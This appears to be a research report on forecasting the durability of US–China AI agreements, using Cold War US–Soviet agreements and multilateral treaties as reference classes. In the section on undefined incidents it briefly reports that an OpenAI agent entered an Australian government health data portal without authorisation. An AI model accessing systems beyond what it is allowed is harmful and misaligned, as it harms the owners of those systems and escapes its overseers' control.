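# Bilateral US–Soviet agreements and broad multilateral treaties as precedents for US–China AI deals

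## What is being compared, and what can a base rate tell a forecaster?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence (AI), and to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). To forecast how long such an arrangement will last, we can start with two groups of earlier agreements on dangerous technology. The first is the agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union made with each other during the Cold War, such as the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. The second is the large treaties that most states have joined, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The large treaties look far more durable, but part of that gap comes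 from how people count, which needs to be corrected before anyone draws lessons from the history.

### Reference classes, base rates and hazard rates

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. If two of ten past agreements have ended, the base rate of ending is 20%.

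That 20% is nearly useless until the forecaster knows how long the ten agreements ran. Suppose they ran for ten years each on average. The class then holds 100 agreement-years (an agreement-year is one agreement in force for one year), and two endings in 100 agreement-years give a hazard rate of 2%, meaning that an agreement still in force has a 2% chance of ending within the next year. A new agreement that faces this risk every year survives ten years with probability $0.98^{10}$, about 82%. Now suppose the ten agreements ran for only two years each. The same two endings fall within 20 agreement-years, the hazard rate is 10%, and ten-year survival drops to $0.9^{10}$, about 35%. (Both sums assume that the risk stays constant. Real risk probably bunches around changes of government and the expiry dates of fixed terms.)

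*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, divides a forecaster's information into singular information, about the case at hand, and distributional information, about outcomes in similar cases. For the AI incident channel, singular information is easy to find. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel's durability would depend on how the sides protect sensitive information. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. Both remarks are plausible, but a forecaster can't derive a probability from either, which is a reason to begin with the base rate.

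Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on the details of a particular case even when those details are thin evidence, and plan badly as a result. A builder finishes on time only if no delivery slips, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial, and people judge that combined chance poorly. A diplomatic channel is similarly vulnerable, since any of several unrelated disputes could close it. Kahneman and Tversky proposed asking first how long similar projects usually take. The forecaster then makes an estimate from the details of the case, checks how well such impressions have predicted outcomes before, and moves the estimate towards the average for similar projects, going further if the impressions predict poorly.

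They only suggested this procedure, and said nobody had yet evaluated it systematically. Four decades later, *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) provided better evidence, from experiments run during four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The experiments randomly assigned forecasters to a control group or to less than an hour of training, which in most versions covered comparison classes among other principles. Training improved accuracy by 6 to 11%, as measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (lower is better). In the fourth year, trained forecasters also ticked boxes to show which principle lay behind each forecast. The 580 explanations that cited comparison classes accompanied forecasts with a mean standardised score of 0.17, against 0.37 for explanations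 that cited no principle. This second result is weaker evidence, because the forecasters reported their own reasoning and those who use comparison classes may be better forecasters for other reasons.

A forecaster still has to decide which class to use, and the choice can change the answer considerably even when every count is correct. Chang and colleagues give the example of Iraq before the 2003 invasion, when 8 of 194 countries, about 4%, had nuclear weapons or were suspected of having them. Widening the question to include chemical and biological weapons raises the base rate to 13%, and narrowing the class to the Middle East gives 17%. Kahneman and Tversky described the trade-off using the sales of a new book. The class of all similar books has plenty of data but mixes unlike books, while the same author's earlier books are the most natural comparison but may be too few to show the full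 range of possible sales.

### The two candidate classes

The narrow US–Soviet agreements are those that set up communication, notification or rules of conduct without capping what either side may build. Besides the hotline, the best-known case is the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) traces to bumped ships and threatening manoeuvres between the two navies in the late 1960s. These agreements are appealing precedents because they involved two armed rivals with little trust and a practical problem that could get out of hand. But the class is small, every case comes from the same two governments, and none includes China. One bad year between the two governments could weaken all their agreements at once, so ten agreements carry less information than ten independent trials would.

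Unlike bilateral agreements, broad conventions, meaning multilateral treaties open to all or most states, provide plentiful data, including data on China's own conduct. NRC's *Treaties and Conventions*, a page from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists 191 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including China and the other four declared nuclear-weapon states, so this one treaty now adds 191 state-years of experience every year. But most of those years come from states in positions nothing like that of the United States or China. A small country's decades of membership in a treaty on weapons it had no prospect of building are weak evidence of what a superpower will do.

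Researchers on AI governance draw on both bilateral and multilateral precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of that literature, lists two-party missile treaties alongside the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. A single arrangement could also move from one class to the other over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sketches what it labels a hypothetical path that begins with measures between the United States and China and gradually takes in other states.

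### "Bilateral or multilateral" hides four differences

This choice is usually described as bilateral versus multilateral. But the typical US–Soviet hotline-style agreement differs from the typical convention in the breadth of its subject, whether it caps anything, and its legal form, as well as in its number of parties. These features do not have to occur together.

The number of parties to an agreement does not determine whether it sets a cap. Some two-party agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union limited weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) names the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). The multilateral Early Notification Convention requires its members to report nuclear accidents whose radiation could cross a border, but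 it does not limit their reactors. It came into force on 27 October 1986, a month after its adoption, and OECD-NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, including four international organisations. Its subject is closer to that of an AI incident channel than any missile treaty's is.

The number of parties to an agreement also doesn't determine how broad its subject is. The United Nations' *Convention on the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, 1972* (1977), in force since 15 July 1977, has many parties but covers a practical subject similar to that of the Incidents at Sea agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, covers disarmament, the spread of weapons and the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

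The kind of agreement a writer is studying can determine which precedents they count. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) wanted precedents for a cap on the computing power used to train AI, so he surveyed treaties that restrain weapons or pollution, from START to the Paris Agreement. His list mixes bilateral and multilateral treaties and includes no hotline. That is reasonable for his purpose, but a forecaster who used the same list for the incident channel would unknowingly be treating the channel like a cap.

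Legal form is the least visible of the four. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's 1980 text of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, and adds that unwritten agreements keep whatever legal force they have. The convention does not apply to earlier treaties, and the United States has signed but not ratified it, so it is useful here mainly for its terms. The United States also distinguishes treaties that need the Senate's consent from executive agreements, which a president concludes without that vote. Incidents at Sea took effect without a Senate vote on the day it was signed; the catalogue entry for the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* gives 25 May 1972 for both signature and entry into force.

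Joint statements and spoken understandings rank below these forms. As far as the public record shows, the AI incident channel is based on two parallel statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). The White House text refers to "SI incidents" and a next exchange "by November", while the Chinese text refers to "AI incidents" and an exchange "in November".

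| Arrangement | Parties | Subject | Caps anything? | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | 2 | Conduct of ships and aircraft | No | Written agreement, in force on signature |
| INF Treaty | 2 | One class of missiles | Yes | Ratified treaty |
| Early Notification Convention | 136 | Nuclear accidents | No | Multilateral treaty |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 191 | Nuclear weapons and energy | Yes, for states without the weapons | Multilateral treaty |
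| AI incident channel, 2026 | 2 | AI incidents | No | Parallel statements |

An agreement's form affects how easily a forecaster can tell when it ended. Leaving a treaty takes a formal written act, usually with a notice period, so there is a date on record. A joint statement can lapse without anyone doing anything, so records of informal arrangements tend to miss endings and can make the weakest commitments look durable.

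### Counting rules

All counts run to 4 December 2026. An agreement still in force on that day contributes its years up to then and no ending.

| Status | Meaning | Counts as an ending? |
|---|---|---|
| Ended | A party withdrew, or the agreement expired with no replacement in force | Yes |
| Completed or superseded | The parties finished the task, or put a later agreement in its place | No |
| Interrupted | Still in force, but one side refused a scheduled meeting, inspection or call for political reasons | No |
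| Never operated | Signed, but the parties never brought it into force or into use | No; listed separately |

The rule on superseded agreements follows the Vienna Convention, under which a later treaty on the same subject can terminate the earlier one if the parties intend it to. Counting these replacements as failures would make governments look worse for improving their agreements. Agreements that never operated add no agreement-years, but omitting them would make the class look more successful than it is, since a forecaster at signature cannot know which agreements will never operate. A withdrawal counts from the day it takes effect, because the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke its notice until then. Notices still running at the cut-off appear separately.

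For broad conventions the matching unit of exposure is the party-year, one state's membership of one treaty for one year.

An agreement is in force while it legally binds its parties, in use while they hold the meetings and answer the calls it provides for, and obeyed while they follow its terms. An agreement can easily meet some of these conditions but not others. Two governments can remain bound by an agreement after breaking off diplomatic relations, or meet every year under rules that their ship captains ignore.

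### Why the two survival figures measure different events

Let $h$ be the probability that any one party leaves an agreement in a given year, and suppose for now that parties decide independently. A two-party agreement survives the year only if both stay, so it ends with probability

$$1-(1-h)^2 = 2h-h^2 \approx 2h.$$

A convention with 150 parties loses about $150h$ of them in that year and stays in force. Under the Vienna Convention, a withdrawal releases only the state that withdraws. Even if membership falls below the number needed for the treaty to enter into force, the treaty continues unless its text says otherwise.

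If $h$ is 1%, the two-party agreement has a 1.99% chance of ending each year and an 18.2% chance ($1-0.99^{20}$) of ending within ten years. Each member of the convention has a 90.4% chance ($0.99^{10}$) of staying for the full ten years, so about 14 of the 150 leave and 136 remain.

| Event within ten years, with $h$ = 1% | Probability |
|---|---|
| The two-party agreement ends | 18.2% |
| At least one of the 150 parties leaves the convention | Over 99.99% |
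| The convention goes out of force because parties left | Practically zero |
| The United States or China leaves the convention | 18.2% |

Every state in this example behaves identically, yet almost a fifth of the bilateral agreements fail within a decade and none of the conventions do. The whole gap arises because one departure ends a two-party agreement but has little effect on a convention. Someone who compared only the survival of the documents might wrongly conclude that wide membership makes states keep their word.

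The survival of a US–China agreement is therefore comparable to the United States and China both remaining parties to a multilateral treaty. With the same $h$, each has a ten-year probability of 81.8%. Kahneman and Tversky similarly recommended comparing projects by percentage overrun when they are too different to compare by cost, which gives a usable reference class. A forecaster who takes a withdrawal rate per party-year from the conventions has to roughly double it before comparing it with a hazard rate per agreement-year.

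The doubling assumes that the two governments decide independently whether to leave. If they always left together, the yearly risk would be $h$ and the ten-year risk 9.6%, so with positive correlation the ten-year risk lies between 9.6% and 18.2%. A larger worry is that $h$ may differ between bilateral and multilateral agreements, since an average over 150 states need not describe the two most powerful ones. The law also makes a bilateral treaty easier to leave. Under the Vienna Convention, a material breach of a bilateral treaty entitles the other party to terminate it. In a multilateral treaty, the injured state can at most suspend its own obligations, in whole or in part, and termination requires the unanimous agreement of all the other parties. If this difference affects how governments behave, bilateral agreements are more fragile than the arithmetic alone implies, and only the historical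 record can show by how much.

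## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

The United States and China have put very little of what they have agreed on AI in writing. Since May 2024 they have held one round of official talks on AI, published matching sentences about nuclear weapons, and announced a dialogue and an incident channel. According to an American official, they also reached an understanding on military AI, but it does not appear in any published statement. Nothing they have published on AI contains an end date, an exit clause or a way to check compliance.

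### The 2024 talks and the nuclear statement

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to set up government talks on AI at a summit near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). When officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, they discussed AI's risks and global governance, according to the chronology in CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a feature from China's state broadcaster. Xu and Yang (2024) reported in China Daily that both sides called the meeting "constructive". The two governments issued separate summaries. The United States mentioned its concern about misuse of AI, including by China, and China objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. They issued no joint text and set no date for a second round.

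The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risk, while Beijing treated the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had with climate talks. If that is right, Beijing would have a reason to hold the talks only when relations are good, whatever is happening in AI.

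Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024. According to a translated CCTV News report, the two leaders confirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military uses of AI prudently and responsibly. The White House's account of the meeting made the same two points. This is the clearest case of both governments publicly stating the same commitment on AI, but its form is weak because each side only put it in its own summary of the meeting. Neither summary explained what human control requires, so a system that recommends a launch to an officer who has two minutes to decide might satisfy the commitment.

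No official AI talks followed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, dates the last official dialogue to May 2024 and calls the gap of more than two years remarkable, given how fast the technology was moving. Under the counting rules set out earlier, the Geneva talks were neither ended nor interrupted, because nobody withdrew and no further meeting was scheduled that either side could refuse. A forecaster who counts only refusals would therefore record no failures, even though the dialogue met only once.

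### The September 2026 dialogue and channel

The two governments took up AI again under President Donald Trump. After his visit to Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). By July the two sides were planning what Asia Times (2026), citing Reuters, described as the first official AI dialogue of Trump's presidency. Just before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026).

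The two governments announced the results separately. The American text is part of a long White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese text is the seventh of eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The wording below follows *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, which quotes both.

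| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agree on "the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
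| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The differences between the two texts are small. An exchange in October would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one. Both texts refer to a "next" exchange, which implies that the governments had already held one, perhaps the talks before the summit. Both governments agreed only to establish the channel, so neither text states that it existed in September.

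The two governments disagreed over the name. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and its own text used "AI". The term has no legal effect on the channel, but Beijing declined to confirm an agreement that the White House had announced. That is a reason for caution about later agreements that only American officials describe.

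The leaders also described their aims differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, while Xi, at the White House, called for AI to stay under human control (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). In a Chinese account, Xi added that the two countries should use their respective strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other (Global Times, *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action*, 2026). The United States has done the opposite, tightening its controls on advanced chips three days before the leaders next met.

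Neither text includes terms on duration, withdrawal or verification, and the only meeting they provide for is the one in November. Press reports often make the arrangement sound firmer. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) calls the dialogue "regular", and CCTV News describes the channel as an institutionalised mechanism. Other results of the summit are firmer. Xinhua's list says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, and Mint reports that the two governments extended their trade truce by two months past its expiry on 10 November. The public record shows no plan for a similar memorandum on the AI channel, and the channel has no expiry date that would force the governments to decide whether to keep it.

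### What the governments have not settled about the channel

Neither text defines an incident. The American proposal covered threats to national security, which could mean almost anything. The experts VOA interviewed differed on what would count. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close.

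In June 2026 an agent built by the American company OpenAI entered an Australian government health data portal. Had the portal been Chinese, Triolo's test would have required a call to Beijing, and Chan's probably would not have. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government could plausibly report an accident, but it seems to have little reason to report an attack it had ordered.

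A second problem, illustrated by the Australian case, is that a government can pass on only what it knows. According to CCTV News, OpenAI did not notice the breach until a review in August, and told Australia by email on 10 September. Triolo said both governments would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Without those systems, a warning could arrive three months late even if the channel worked as designed.

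Nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. So far the discussions have run through Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who also handle trade between the two countries. A collapse of the trade talks might therefore end the AI contacts too. That risk was lower when the National Security Council and the State Department led for the American side.

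Reports conflict on whether the channel is operating yet. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News in early October that he understood it was already running. But VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in mid-November that the channel was not yet operational and that communication had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The Reuters account is better evidence because it is later and comes from people briefed on the preparations, while Rudd gave no source. Rudd may have been referring to those direct contacts.

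### Shenzhen, and the dialogue promised for November

Bessent said on 10 November that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

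He described it in two ways that do not quite match. One version is that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and the other is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second would allow a drone to pick its own targets in an offensive ordered by a general, which the first arguably forbids. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have yet to decide which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

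There is no Chinese wording to settle the matter. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Xinhua line in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't mention military decisions. VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Xi's remark and the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons make it believable that the leaders agreed on something of this kind. However, the understanding is much broader than the nuclear statement and much less well documented, since everything known about its content comes from one American official.

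On 20 November, Trump made the broader claim that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Trump had been reluctant to add any guardrails in September, and in Shenzhen he told the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The remark may signal a change of policy, or it may lead to nothing.

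As of 4 December 2026, there is no confirmation that the November dialogue took place. The reports on the summit by KJZZ, VOA and The Straits Times describe no session, and KJZZ reports that the trip mostly produced agreements to keep talking. This is only weak evidence that no session occurred, because officials can meet quietly and either government could later count the leaders' own conversation as the promised dialogue. The lack of confirmation also doesn't mean that either government refused to hold one. The leaders were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

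### The multilateral texts

Both governments have also dealt with AI in larger groups, though seldom on the same side of a contested text.

| Text | United States | China | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, November 2023 | Joined | Joined | Political statement |
| UN General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Proposed it | Joined the consensus | Recommendation |
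| UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, July 2024 | Joined the consensus | Proposed it | Recommendation |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, opened September 2024 | Signed | Outside it | Binds states that ratify |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI, September 2024 | Endorsed | Declined | Political statement |
| Paris AI summit statement, February 2025 | Declined | Joined | Political statement |
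| San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains, November 2026 | Joined with nine partners | Outside it | Political statement |

Only the Council of Europe convention is a treaty, and the United States is not a party because it has signed but not ratified it. No binding multilateral treaty on AI includes both countries, so AI treaties do not yet provide a record for estimating how often either country withdraws.

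The United States has since turned against international governance of AI. It voted in February 2026 against appointing a UN scientific panel on AI, and it has asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan reports. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China supports a larger role for the UN and has been assembling its own partners. Asia Times counts 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, that entered AI partnerships with China at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. When the United States announced the San Francisco Declaration four days before the Shenzhen meeting, China's foreign ministry objected to "closed, exclusive groupings". On present policy, the US–China talks look unlikely to grow into a broad convention soon.

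### Three questions to forecast

None of the arrangements so far caps AI development. The understandings on nuclear weapons and military decisions restrict how a government may use AI, but don't limit what it can build. A cap therefore needs a separate question, conditional on someone signing one.

1. Will the AI incident channel still formally exist on 26 September 2031, five years after the announcement? The answer is yes if neither government has withdrawn and if, in the last two of those years, at least one of them has officially described the channel, or a successor, as being in place. A statement that the two sides still plan to open it is not enough. The test requires this positive evidence because an informal channel can lapse without any announcement. A channel that exists and that nobody has ever used still counts as a yes.

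2. Will the two governments hold every scheduled session of the dialogue until 26 September 2029? A session counts if both governments confirm that it took place no more than a month after the date they had set. They must also hold at least one in each twelve-month period, since otherwise a dialogue with nothing on its calendar would pass, as the Geneva talks would have done. The November 2026 exchange is the first test, and without confirmation of a session by the end of December the answer is already no.

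3. If the United States and China sign an agreement that caps AI development, for instance by limiting the computing power used to train a model, will it be in force five years after signature? A later agreement that replaces the cap with another counts as a yes. The clock starts at signature so that a cap which the governments sign and never bring into force counts as a failure.

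## How long have the narrow US–Soviet agreements lasted?

Of the nine narrow US–Soviet agreements examined here, eight came into operation, and neither Washington nor Moscow has announced that it is leaving any of the eight. The hotline is 63 years old and the two newest agreements date from 1990, so all eight survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, with Russia taking its place. However, some demand so little that neither side would gain much by ending them. Incidents at Sea, the best documented, appears to have gone more than five years without its yearly meeting.

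### Nine agreements on a fixed list

The list below covers the main agreements on communication, notification and conduct from 1963 to 2000, whether or not they succeeded, because a forecaster who looked only at famous successes would overestimate how often such agreements succeed. It includes the Joint Data Exchange Center, which the two governments agreed to build but never opened.

| Agreement | In force since | Duration and exit | Known interruptions | Status on 4 December 2026 |
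|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 20 June 1963 | No fixed term, no exit clause | None | In force |
| Accidents Measures | 30 September 1971 | Unlimited, no exit clause | None | In force |
| Incidents at Sea | 25 May 1972 | Three years, renewing automatically; six months' notice | 1985 review postponed | In force; last announced review in May 2021 |
| Prevention of Nuclear War | 22 June 1973 | Unlimited, no exit clause | None; it schedules no meetings | In force |
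| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | 15 September 1987 | Unlimited; 12 months' notice | None | In force |
| Missile launch notification | 31 May 1988 | Unlimited; 12 months' notice | None | In force |
| Dangerous Military Activities | 1 January 1990 | No fixed term; six months' notice | None | In force |
| Strategic exercise notification | 1 January 1990 | No fixed term; written notice | None | In force |
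| Joint Data Exchange Center | Signed 4 June 2000 | Irrelevant, as the centre never opened | – | Never operated |

"In force" here means that neither government has publicly given notice of leaving. This is weaker evidence than a recent official confirmation, and the last confirmation for several of these agreements is years old. A secret withdrawal is unlikely, because a government that wants to leave has to tell the other, which would usually have a reason to complain. An agreement is much more likely to have fallen out of use while remaining legally binding.

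The hotline's upgrades count as part of the original agreement. The two governments signed separate agreements to modernise the link in 1971 and 1984. Counting these as new cases would add about 98 agreement-years but almost no evidence, since the governments would have no reason to maintain the 1984 fax equipment if they abandoned the hotline.

### The hotline

The two governments set up the hotline in response to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*. Until then they had no fast way to reach each other. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent urgent messages home by telegram, and a runner carried each one to the Western Union office. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) quotes the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who recalled praying that the runner would not stop to chat with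 a girl.

The hotline carried text rather than speech. The first version connected two teletype terminals by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each side wrote in its own language and the receiving side translated. Writing gave leaders time to think and avoided the mistakes an interpreter might make during a live call. The 1971 upgrade added satellite circuits, and the 1984 upgrade let each side send maps and photographs.

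The hotline's first serious use came during the Six-Day War of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the Liberty, an American intelligence ship off the Sinai coast, the United States launched carrier aircraft to help it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the planes were going and why, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't take them for an attack on Egypt. This is close to the purpose of an incident channel, which is to let one government explain an alarming event before another misreads it.

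Leaders also used the hotline over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but the invasion went ahead. Ruhl warns that the hotline's effect is hard to judge, since most crisis messages are classified and there is no Cold War without a hotline to compare against. The 1967 messages show that leaders found it useful, but not how the crisis would have gone with only ambassadors and telegrams.

There are few recent statements about the use of the 1963 hotline. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, told the Russian news agency TASS that the US and Russian presidents had a secure line that could also carry video, but that they weren't using it at the time. He seems to have meant a more modern presidential line than the 1963 text link, so his answer doesn't establish that the original was no longer used. Even if it was, that would not breach the 1963 memorandum, which requires each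 government to maintain its end of the link but not to send anything over it.

### The collisions that led to Incidents at Sea

The hotline connected heads of government, but the more frequent danger in the 1960s was that American and Soviet ships would collide while their captains tried to intimidate each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks in March 1968. Two months later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past the carrier Essex. Moscow did not accept until November 1970, according to FAS. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that collisions involving destroyers in April 1970 and October 1971 made the need for rules obvious.

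Once the talks began, naval staffs finished them in two nine-day sessions, in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. Smith thinks the talks went quickly because they were practical and the negotiators kept them away from politicians and the press. The navies may also have had an easier problem than most diplomats do, since a collision at sea damages both ships.

The agreement sets rules for how commanders behave when they meet. Ships must take steps to avoid collision, stay out of the other side's formations and avoid manoeuvring in heavy traffic. A ship watching another must keep far enough away not to endanger or hinder it. Crews may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights at their bridges. Pilots may not practise attacks on ships, perform aerobatics over them or drop hazardous objects nearby.

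Some of the rules require each side to communicate its intentions. Ships manoeuvring close together must use accepted international signals, and ships must warn nearby vessels when submarines are exercising. During the agreement's first year, the two navies added special signals so that captains without a common language could tell each other what they were about to do. Each side also gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of planned actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

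None of these rules sets a minimum distance in metres. That left room for arguments about how close was too close, but it spared the negotiators from having to find one distance that suited destroyers, trawlers and bombers. The rules also don't cover encounters between two submerged submarines, whose operations both navies wanted to keep secret.

### Complaints, yearly reviews and automatic renewal

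A captain who saw a violation reported it to his own navy, which could complain to the other through the naval attaché in its capital without having to go through the foreign ministries. Delegations from the two navies met once a year, alternating between Moscow and the United States, to review the year's cases. The US Navy stamped papers for these meetings "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY", according to the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association for naval officers. Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s, recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had broken the rules and saying that the man would be punished. The admiral probably would not have said this in front of reporters.

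The first review opened in Washington on 14 May 1973. Vice Admiral John Weinel, who led the American delegation, told his team not to posture or look for secrets, and to admit that the Russians might be right (Winkler 2016, *Trust Began with a Lie*). On 22 May the two sides signed a protocol protecting nonmilitary ships, in which each promised not to make simulated attacks on them. The protocol took effect the same day, so the review had filled a gap in the agreement within a year of its signing.

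The renewal clause makes it easy for the agreement to continue. The first term was three years, and the agreement renews for three more at a time unless one side gives six months' written notice. Neither side gave notice before the eighteenth renewal, which took effect on 25 May 2026 and runs until May 2029. Two of the renewals came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. If extending the agreement had required a positive decision, an American president would have had to sign an agreement with Russia both times.

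### What a fall in incidents can prove

The usual evidence that the agreement worked is that incidents became rarer. Winkler writes that they "dropped off substantially" in its first decade. John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1985 that their frequency was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Neither statement comes with a count, so we don't know how large the drop was.

Even exact figures would not show how much of the fall in incidents the agreement caused. The count also depends on how often the two navies met. If ships met half as often, incidents would halve even if crews behaved no better. The agreement was also part of a general thaw, signed at the same Moscow summit as two arms treaties, and Soviet commanders may have received orders to act with more restraint for reasons that had little to do with its text. The two governments also negotiated after an unusually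 bad run of collisions, and the following years would probably have been better even without an agreement.

The figures could also mislead in the other direction, because more careful reporting would raise the count even if behaviour had improved. Before 1972 a captain might not have reported a close pass. Afterwards he had a list of forbidden acts, a set way to complain and a yearly meeting for which his navy wanted examples.

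Individual complaints are better evidence, because the timing ties the change in behaviour to the agreement. At a news conference in 1983, Lehman said that when a type of Soviet harassment began to form a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". He also said that the Americans had changed their own procedures after the Soviets complained about the way American fighters joined up on bombers approaching US exercises. Lehman was responsible for the US Navy, so he had some interest in saying that its agreement worked. But he could have left out the American concession if he had only wanted credit.

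### From the 1973 war to the 1985 postponement

The agreement's first severe test came in October 1973, five months after the first review. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, the American and Soviet fleets gathered in the eastern Mediterranean, and on 25 October the United States put its forces worldwide on higher alert. The agreement stayed in force, and Weinel flew to Moscow the following year for the second review. The meeting shows that neither navy wanted to give up the arrangement, but it is poor evidence of how captains behaved during the war, when each fleet had strong reasons to keep its weapons pointed at the other.

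The invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 brought the agreement closer to an interruption. In April 1980 the United States sent a landing ship, the Harlan County, to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that Washington claimed six Soviet violations between 11 and 18 April, and that two more incidents followed before the end of the month. The yearly review was due in Moscow on 12 May. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing it, and another admiral asked the Pentagon to approve a ninety-day delay if Hayward wanted one.

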